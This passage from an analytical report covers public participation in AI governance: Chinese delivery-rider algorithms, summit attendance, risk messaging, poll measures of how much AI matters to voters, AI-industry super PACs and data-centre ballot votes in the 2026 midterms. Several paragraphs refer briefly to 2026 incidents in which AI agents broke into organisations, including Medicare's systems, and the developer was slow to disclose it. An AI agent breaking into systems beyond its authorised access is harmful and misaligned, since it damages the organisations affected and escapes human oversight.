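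Other terms can be translated but pick up new associations. Chinese researchers translate "alignment" as *duiqi*, a word that office workers at Chinese technology companies also use for getting colleagues to agree on a plan, which makes aligning AI sound easier than it is.

People who read only English can also miss whole debates. One of the largest arguments about automated systems in China began on 8 September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* published a long report on food delivery riders, whose title translates as "Delivery Drivers, Trapped in the System". It described how the platforms' software kept shortening the time allowed for each delivery, so riders ran red lights and drove against traffic to avoid penalties. The report spread across Chinese social media within hours.

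The platform Ele.me responded the next day with a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Many readers objected that the company was leaving its own decision to customers. Its rival Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway. In July 2021, seven government agencies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm". Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 required platforms to protect workers' pay and rest.

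People could hold this debate without using the word *anquan* in the sense that Bengio's report does, and it had nothing to do with frontier models. But it achieved more than most English-language campaigns about AI, since a published complaint led to company concessions within days and to rules within two years. It also depended on official permission, because Chinese censors can remove such an article. The government was already tightening its control over technology companies, so the critics were pushing for something officials favoured.

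English speakers depend on a few intermediaries to follow such debates. One is Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that publishes reports in English on AI safety work in China. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Which countries take part

In *Governing AI for Humanity*, a United Nations advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN system. It found that seven countries had joined all of them, 68 had joined some, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say", according to a UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*.

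This result depends partly on which initiatives were counted. A draft presentation on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists the seven countries as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. These are the members of the G7, and because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, no other country could have joined all seven initiatives. The count left out two General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all its member states adopted. Belonging to the European Union also did not count as taking part when the EU had signed. Even so, the 118 included nine of the 60 leading countries in AI, and a lack of interest is unlikely to explain their absence.

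Three meetings since 2023 show how far attendance has grown:

| Meeting | Countries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU, signed | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 118 attended; 86 had endorsed the text by 21 February | Non-binding declaration and voluntary projects |
| Geneva, July 2026 | 163 sent delegations | Summary by the two chairs |

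India's meeting was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The attendance figure, which matches the UN's 118 by coincidence, comes from The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The number of endorsements comes from Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026), which also lists two international organisations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 countries and organisations.

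Both the United States and China endorsed the text. But the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year holiday, and one participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

The focus of the summits had changed by the time the new countries joined. Bletchley was about catastrophic risk, while the main results in New Delhi were a charter for wider access to AI and shared collections of tools, including some for testing safety. Wider access is a sensible priority for a government whose citizens can't get the technology, but it doesn't change who makes decisions about releases. Companies signed separate commitments in New Delhi that, according to the Frontier Model Forum, recognised the need for better testing in languages other than English. This is a modest gain on a safety question that earlier summits had neglected. India's government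 also announced eight home-grown models to serve the country's 22 recognised languages.

The UN's scientific panel spreads its seats more widely among countries than the summits do. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States and eight from Africa. These figures slightly overstate the geographic spread, because some members work outside the country they are listed under. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton, and Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, teaches in Canada. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, paid for the panel's support staff or helped in kind. The members had three months to write their first report, and they acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. Broadening that evidence takes much longer than appointing a more diverse panel.

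The panel also repeated the old figure, writing that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The 2024 count did not support so strong a claim, and the claim was out of date by the time the panel presented it to governments at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN has 193 members and 163 delegations attended, so more than 80 of the 118 countries must have been there. António Guterres, the secretary-general, told the opening session that the Dialogue gave "every country a seat at the table" (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026).

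Attendees did not get much time to speak. More than 3,000 people came, and giving each delegation five minutes would have taken more than 13 hours. The United Nations also accepted written submissions, including from individuals, and received 1,532. It lists four organisations that helped people from developing countries to attend: two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry. In a notice to journalists, the ITU ruled out individuals without a formal affiliation, which makes it harder for freelance reporters to attend. The programme in the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* included an online side event about South Asia called "Participation Without Power".

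The Dialogue is designed to involve no negotiations. The UN says this lets countries take part as equals, without the constraints of formal bargaining. It probably helps small delegations, which can't follow several drafting groups at once. But if a delegate from Malawi objects to how developers test their models, the most she can hope for is a line in the chairs' summary, and the developers don't have to answer her. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

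### Opening with extinction or with something closer

The danger that campaigners mention first affects who listens. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. The group ranked the harms by how willing people were to act on them, using an index on which the top harm, environmental damage, scored 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest of all. The scores are relative, so they don't mean that only 14% of people would act on extinction.

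Warnings about extinction work better on a smaller audience. ControlAI, a campaign group with a tiny staff, led with extinction risk when lobbying British parliamentarians, and more than a hundred of them from several parties have publicly backed its call for safety measures. A legislator in a meeting can ask questions for half an hour and has the power to act on the answers. Someone who sees a headline on the bus has neither advantage, and may reasonably conclude that nothing she does will matter.

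Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In their experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about individual readers, but it doesn't show whether a parliamentary committee with limited time would consider both subjects.

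Opening with something closer to daily life also has a weakness, because people who join over one harm want a remedy for that harm. A family angry about its electricity bill wants the data centre to go elsewhere or pay for its own power. It may have no view on whether a developer should publish its test results. Campaigns sometimes widen. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in Britain in 2017, having seen large amounts of material about self-harm online, her father campaigned against the platforms that had recommended it. The argument widened from harmful posts to how companies design their products, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. But that remedy was close to the original complaint, whereas a model's safety tests have much less to do with an electricity bill.

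The break-ins of 2026 are a better opening than either. An Australian can picture an AI agent inside Medicare's computers without imagining the end of humanity, and would naturally go on to ask how OpenAI had tested the agent and why the company took so long to tell anyone. The best example will differ by country, since an incident in Sydney means little to people in Nairobi. The UN panel suggests that an AI scam in East Africa might use mobile money and a local language, and a campaigner there could start with that example.

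### Summaries, interpreters and machine translation

Plain-language summaries are the cheapest remedy, but their most common fault is keeping the alarming claims while leaving out the details. Dickinson (2026) opens *AI explained*, a UN News article about the panel's report, by stating that AI is moving too fast for governments to keep up. Anyone can understand that, but it doesn't identify a decision that readers could dispute. A useful summary of a system card would state which test gave the most worrying result, what the company did about it and who made the decision, with a page number for each.

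Medicine offers a model for explaining AI systems to the public. European law requires companies that run clinical trials to publish a summary of the results for laypeople. Drug makers must also test the package leaflet on ordinary readers. Under the Commission's guidance, at least 90% of them should be able to find a given piece of information, and 90% of those should be able to show that they understand it. An AI developer could test the summary of a system card in the same way with a few dozen people. An outside auditor should also check the summary against the full document.

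Machine translation would let far more people read the full documents, but it is least reliable for the languages whose speakers need it most. In 2021, doctors in California had native speakers check Google's translations of hospital discharge instructions. The translations kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 82% in Chinese and 55% in Armenian. Software has improved a great deal since, but systems trained on text will probably always do worse in languages with little of it. Safety documents also give ordinary words special meanings, so a translation of "novice" that is correct by the dictionary still misleads readers, who have no reason to suspect a problem.

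Speech recognition programs are known to invent words during silence, which can put false lines into automatic transcripts. In June 2026 the General Assembly held a briefing on the scientific panel, and the United Nations (2026) posted a machine-made transcript with a warning that it might contain errors. For what seems to be the first 23 minutes of the recording, before the chair opened the meeting, the transcript shows only an unnamed speaker repeating "I'm sorry" and "It's okay". Readers wouldn't mistake these lines for part of the meeting, but they could easily accept an invented sentence in the middle of a speech, especially if they were using the transcript because they couldn't follow the speech.

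Human interpreters make fewer such mistakes and can ask a speaker what she meant. But they are expensive, help only the people at the meeting, and have to choose between *sûreté* and *sécurité* in a second or two. Organisers could settle such choices beforehand by publishing a glossary in each language and inviting comments from people who work in that language. The UN panel's definitions would be a good place to start, because they are short and already exist in Spanish.

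## How much AI risk matters to voters

Most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI. They also worry about prices, wars and much else, so whether politicians have to act on AI depends on how much it matters to voters compared with other issues.

### Why politicians can ignore a majority

In April 2013, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the US Senate, six votes short of the 60 it needed. About nine in ten Americans favoured checks on all gun buyers, and a school shooting in Connecticut four months earlier had kept the subject in the news. A common explanation for the bill's failure is that senators knew voters who opposed it were more likely than those who supported it to change their vote over guns.

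The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people follow only a few issues closely. An issue public is the group that cares enough about an issue to follow it, write to officials about it or choose a candidate because of it. An issue public can succeed even if it is small. In 2020, British students protested against software that had graded them in place of cancelled exams, and the government withdrew the grades. Kieslich and colleagues, who mention this case, observe that such protests usually target a specific system and start with the people it might treat badly. Unlike the students, who had seen their grades, the people a future AI model might harm don't know who they are.

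Low salience also helps companies. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that managers usually get their way on technical subjects that few voters follow, because politicians rely on the managers' expertise and don't lose votes by doing so. Once voters pay attention, politicians can gain by opposing the managers. By this argument, greater public attention to AI could weaken developers' influence even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

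But politicians aren't completely free to ignore an issue that voters rank low. R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) describes legislators who also guess what voters might care about by the next election if an opponent or a disaster draws attention to it. A senator who sees that AI is far down voters' list of priorities may still hesitate to vote against safety testing, since one serious incident could bring that vote to wide public attention.

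### How attention rises and falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups know about a problem, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
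4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it had before the cycle began.

Downs thought a problem would probably go through this cycle if it hurt only a minority, if its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it wasn't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, because it has seriously hurt few people so far and both companies and users benefit from it. It fits the third badly, because developers keep giving journalists something new to report. Attention to AI could therefore last longer than Downs's account suggests. His cycle also describes only some American issues, and other issues need not follow it.

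Public attention to an issue can fall quickly even when the issue remains unsettled, as happened recently with abortion. In December 2024, 16% of Americans who named problems for the government to work on mentioned abortion or women's rights, but only 4% did a year later, according to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a survey of 1,146 adults.

Downs also noticed that agencies and laws created when public interest is highest tend to survive after it fades, so timing matters. Australia's prime minister plans to introduce his bill on AI incidents in 2027, and voters may have lost interest by then.

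### Three ways to measure salience

The strictest method is to ask an open-ended question. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) asks Americans "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and gives them no list. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer that Gallup classed under "Advancement of computers/technology". These respondents had to think of the subject unaided and put it above everything else. Someone who fears that a chatbot will replace her may answer "jobs", which Gallup could count as a different problem.

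Most issues score low on open-ended questions. When the Pew Research Center asked voters one during the 2026 campaign, government ethics came second with only 9%, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. AI can't have received more than 9%.

Another method is to show people a list and let them choose a few priorities. Navigator, a polling project, asks registered voters which issues are most important for the president and Congress to focus on, and measures the share who put each issue in their top five. The list reminds people of issues they might have forgotten, but the limit of five makes them leave some out.

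The third method is to name each issue and have people rate it separately. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th out of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84%. These ratings run high because people don't have to choose between issues. The shares for the 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. People may also be reluctant to seem indifferent to an issue the pollster chose to include.

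| Poll | What people had to do | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | Name the country's most important problem, without a list | 1% (computers and technology) |
| Navigator, 2026 | Choose up to five priorities from a list | 21% |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | Say which tasks should be high priorities for Congress | About 40% (new laws to regulate AI) |
| Pew, autumn 2026 | Rate each issue's importance to their vote | 44% ("very important") |
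| Exit poll, November 2026 | Say how big a factor each issue was in their vote | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" (AI and data centres) |

The polls in the table differ in much more than their dates, so their results can't be read as a rise from 1% to 56%. Gallup interviewed adults, Navigator and Pew interviewed registered voters, and the exit poll covered people who had voted. The polls also named the subject differently. Wanting Congress to pass new laws on AI, for example, isn't the same as basing a vote on it.

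AI's rank also depends on which other issues a poll lists, so a campaigner who wants AI to look important can choose a favourable poll. AI regulation ranked directly after immigration and petrol prices in an Emerson College poll, according to UA.News, but below education, energy policy and violent crime in Pew's.

### Worry stayed level while salience rose

Polls track changes in opinion more reliably when they repeat the same question. Reuters/Ipsos found in October 2026 that 62% of Americans thought AI could get out of control, about the same as in August 2025. Meanwhile, the share of voters who named AI as a priority in Navigator's polls rose from 7% to 21%. Voters were evidently not much more likely to believe in the danger than before, but more of them wanted politicians to deal with it.

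Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 12.18.2025* (2025) gives December 2025 results for 21 items, ranging from 57% to 4%, with an average of about 22%. If the list has stayed much the same since then, the rise to 21% has moved AI from near the bottom to only roughly average.

The November exit poll of nearly 80,000 voters gave a similar result. In it, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor, compared with about 90% for corruption and about 90% for the cost of living. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise described data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. The 23% who answered "crucial" may include people who want more data centres. Voters also may not know why they voted as they did, or may choose a reason afterwards that fits the candidate they already preferred.

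AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked about AI both on its own and alongside other issues. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But only about four in ten voters considered new AI laws a high priority for the next Congress, compared with eight in ten for lowering living costs and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. A legislator could reasonably conclude from these results that voters would welcome an AI law but would not hold it against her if she didn't pass one.

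Even voters who care a great deal about AI can vote on it only if they see a difference between the candidates. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, as did 49% in the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because nearly two in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said they trusted both parties equally. Voters had a clearer choice on local data centres, which many Democrats campaigned against and President Trump supported.

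### "Could destroy humanity" and "high risk of extinction"

In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans agreed that AI could destroy humanity one day. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of the 2,545 adults in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of human extinction. These results are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction over the next century can agree that AI "could" destroy humanity "one day" and still deny that the risk is high. A campaigner or company that quotes only the figure that suits its case leaves out something important about what people believe.

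The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll also shows how extinction compares with other dangers, because people rated them all on the same scale:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Adults who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

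Extinction came last, but a third of the population still saw a high risk of it. Democrats were more likely to see a high risk (40%) than Republicans (24%). Hacking came first in a year when AI agents had broken into several organisations, although the poll can't show that these incidents were the reason.

Voters who worry about AI don't generally want it abolished. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people worried about AI models acting on their own to harm humans, and even more worried about people using models to harm others. Very few wanted development to stop completely. Most preferred slowing it down to stopping it, because they thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Employees of AI developers took a similar position in "Pacing the Frontier", though the survey may have encouraged people to choose slowing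 down by presenting it as the moderate option.

### What "AI" means to a voter

The exit poll question covered AI and data centres together, so the 23% who called the issue crucial could have been thinking about electricity bills, their jobs, losing control of AI, or all of these. Nazzaro and Frazin's news report, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, presented the 23% and the 33% as answers about data centres alone. It also quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI and their anger about energy prices. He may be right, but his group has an interest in interpreting the vote that way.

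People's explanations give him limited support. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65% opposed data centres in their community. When asked to explain, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which, unlike a complaint about noise or water, is an objection to an AI safety decision in the sense used here.

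On the other hand, the CBS exit poll found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Distrust of AI may make people more likely to believe that a data centre will drain the local reservoir, even if water is the only objection they raise. Party loyalty could also explain the pattern, since Democrats are more negative about both AI and data centres.

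People's concerns about AI can overlap. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the AP-NORC poll, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A pollster would have to choose whether to record him as worried about work or about loss of control. His feeling of powerlessness may matter more than either worry, because people who think they can do nothing about a problem have little reason to vote on it.

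This ambiguity affects how politicians respond. A governor who wants to satisfy the 23% can refuse a building permit for a data centre, which is visible and within her power. The developer then builds elsewhere, and its next model goes through the same tests as before. To find out whether this would satisfy voters, pollsters could ask half of a sample about AI and the other half about data centres, then let people explain their answers. They could also show people pairs of imaginary candidates with different positions on safety testing, data centres and taxes, to see which differences affect their choice.

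### Germany, Ireland and elsewhere

There is much less evidence on how much AI matters to people outside the United States. The most detailed is from Germany, where Kieslich and colleagues ran 15 surveys with 14,988 respondents in total between May 2020 and April 2021. They asked people which AI issues they considered most important, and found that the majority weren't concerned with AI at all. Those who had thought about it mostly mentioned applications such as self-driving cars. Fairness, accountability and transparency, the principles that appear most often in official guidelines, were the ethical issues people mentioned least.

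These results are too old to describe German opinion now, since the last survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT came out, but they help show who joins an issue public for AI. People with more education and more interest in AI were more likely to be engaged with it, even though Kieslich and colleagues argue that people of lower social status are often the most exposed to its harms. People who had ethical issues in mind were more inclined to take part in public discussions about AI, and also to avoid using it.

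In 2025, Gallup asked adults in 107 countries and territories to name their country's most important problem. *The World's Most Important Problem* (Gallup, 2026) reports that the leading answers were the economy, work, governance and safety. In Ireland, 57% named the economy or the cost of living, so at most 43% named any other problem, including AI. *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (AP, 2026) reports that about a third of Americans named politics and government, one of the highest shares anywhere. Because AI competes with different issues in each country, voters in two countries could be equally worried about it but give it different weight.

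Worry about AI also varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of people in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Italy and Australia may therefore have as much potential for an AI issue public as the United States, but Italians and Australians don't necessarily vote on the issue.

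### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which headlines about AI catastrophe didn't make readers less worried about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't change their hypotheses to suit the results.

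Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. Each participant read randomly assigned headlines, so the headlines very probably caused the rise in concern about catastrophe. This is better evidence than a comparison between people who read different newspapers.

But the experiments have the same weakness as prompted polls. Participants could rate every danger highly, so they didn't have to choose between them. A harder test could make them divide 100 points between dangers or pick a few priorities from a list like Navigator's. Participants also saw only a few headlines, once, while real audiences have seen warnings about AI for years. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

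The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that worrying about one danger from AI usually makes people more likely to worry about others. In the September CBS survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, which fits this view. But that is only a correlation, and it could mean that some people dislike everything about AI.

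Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages get people involved. They concluded that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and can't easily see where they fit into a story about the end of humanity. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, and their paper is a preprint, so independent researchers should repeat the tests. If they are right, warnings about extinction may raise concern without raising salience, which would also fit the British trial in which extinction came last for willingness to act.

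### What raised attention in 2026

Much of the worry about AI, and the attention to it, came before the series of break-ins that began in July, which is the obvious explanation for the rise in Navigator's figures. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Narrative Strategies (2026) surveyed 1,033 voters in June 2026, about a month before Hugging Face announced the attack, and found that 48% had recently heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. Health care was still far ahead of AI as a voting issue in the autumn, so hearing a lot about a subject doesn't make it a priority.

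Local data centre projects had also become a political issue before the incidents. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reported that Georgia Power had raised its bills six times in two years, to about $175 a month for a typical household, and that a Democrat who campaigned against the increases won a seat on the state's utility commission. Analysts attributed rising bills to several causes, including work on the power grid, so data centres may have received more blame than they deserved.

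Living near a building site can't explain all the opposition to data centres. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 78% of people in rural areas and 69% of people in cities opposed a new data centre in their community, though people in cities are much less likely to get one. Most of the urban opponents must have formed their view from the news, politicians or other people.

Fear for jobs grew at the same time. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. Warnings from prominent people may also have contributed, but the main ones in 2026 came within weeks of the incidents. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the warning in his essay, so nobody can cleanly separate the essay's effect from the attack's.

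The election campaign is another possible cause. Democrats had made data centres a theme about a year before the vote, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. By the autumn, 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans, according to the Pew Research Center. Democratic politicians may have persuaded their voters to care, or they may have responded to voters who already did. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't tell whether the opposition to data centres or the support for Democrats came first.

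In an experiment on other issues, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 American news outlets, most of them small, to run stories on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Discussion of those subjects on Twitter rose over the following days. This is strong evidence that reporting causes people to talk about an issue, but people who post on Twitter aren't typical voters, and people who talk about AI for a few days won't necessarily vote on it.

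Researchers could study AI incidents in a similar way. When an incident becomes public during a survey, they can compare people who answered shortly before with people who answered shortly after. Gallup's July survey ran from 1 to 19 July 2026, and Hugging Face announced the attack on the 16th. But Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people a month, so if 1% of them name technology, there are about ten such people to divide between the two groups. The survey also ended two days before OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

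## Elections, hearings, consultations and protests

Voters who care about AI still need a way to pressure someone who can change a safety decision. Most of the channels open to them predate AI, and they differ in who can use them, how much effort or money that takes, which decisions they can change and whether anyone has to reply.

### The 2026 midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Voting takes little more than time, but citizens of other countries, whom American AI models also affect, had no vote. The winners can pass laws that bind developers and summon executives to testify, but they have no duty to answer a voter before the next election.

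Some people also take part in elections by donating money. An individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums, as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs, both funded largely by people in the AI industry, opposed each other on regulation.

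The super PAC Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

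Public First wants stricter regulation. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave its money to an associated non-profit on condition that it not be spent on elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, since a movement whose other costs are covered can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns.

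The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Sledge calculated that $21.3 million of this went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

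The race is poor evidence that money can buy a result, although Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat. The network on his side spent nearly twice as much as the one against him, and the winner held a similar position on AI. Leading the Future's spending may instead have served as a warning to other politicians. A state legislator considering a safety law now knows that sponsoring it could bring $8 million of attacks on her next campaign, and election results don't show how many legislators decide against it.

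Leading the Future also lost some support by attacking Bores. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the attack mobilised advocates of AI safety, and that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after a massive protest from OpenAI's employees. The company's staff had leverage that the public lacked, as they did in 2023 when they helped to bring back Sam Altman.

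### The retreat before November

Both networks spent much less on the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent.

Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, their largest sum for a competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

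The overall results look very different:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Donors from AI developers | Greg and Anna Brockman (OpenAI) | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Supported candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

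These figures come from NDTV Profit, apart from some details about donors. An independent tracker that Stan cites counted only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so the totals depend on what is included.

Leading the Future's success rate of 85% shows little about its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Its losses also show little, because Democrats won control of both chambers, and a swing that large would have defeated many Republicans whoever paid for their advertisements. To isolate the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare the candidates it supported with similar ones it did not.

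Research on other campaigns suggests that the networks were right to concentrate on primaries. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising usually persuade almost nobody in general elections. They can persuade more people in primaries, because voters there can't simply follow their party.

Candidates who win may not do what their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who went on to support state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

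However, Leading the Future needs less from Congress than Public First does. A new law has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, and 41 senators can usually block it. The network's spokesman said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants nothing to pass can therefore succeed with a few dozen friendly legislators, even if voters strongly favour regulation.

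The networks also gave voters little chance to judge the policies at stake. Their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). For example, the first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, praised "American technology investment" and never mentioned AI directly.

Other groups campaigned on AI openly. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, supported Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate race in Michigan. He wants a ban on superintelligence and a federal agency to regulate AI. Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with help from Public First. They could use that experience to write a federal law, but President Trump can veto it.

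### Voting on data centres

Voters in many US towns could decide directly whether to allow data centres. Of 47 local measures, 44 went against data centres and one went in favour, with two still to be counted, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) also reports 44 votes against, 21 of them in Ohio and the others in Kansas, Illinois, Wisconsin, Maine, New Jersey, Florida, California and Nevada.

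The measures included outright bans, temporary moratoriums, limits on energy use and requirements for public approval, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. In Ohio, 11 of the 21 measures were about bans, which won about 73% of the vote on average, WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reported. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

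The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, which doesn't necessarily mean they welcomed a data centre.

The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, points out that nearly half of the successful measures were in one state and that they varied widely in strength. These are good reasons not to treat the count as a national poll. Opponents are also more likely to get a measure onto the ballot in towns where they expect to win, but the margins were often too large for this to fully explain them. In Perry, in north-east Ohio, 87% voted for restrictions.

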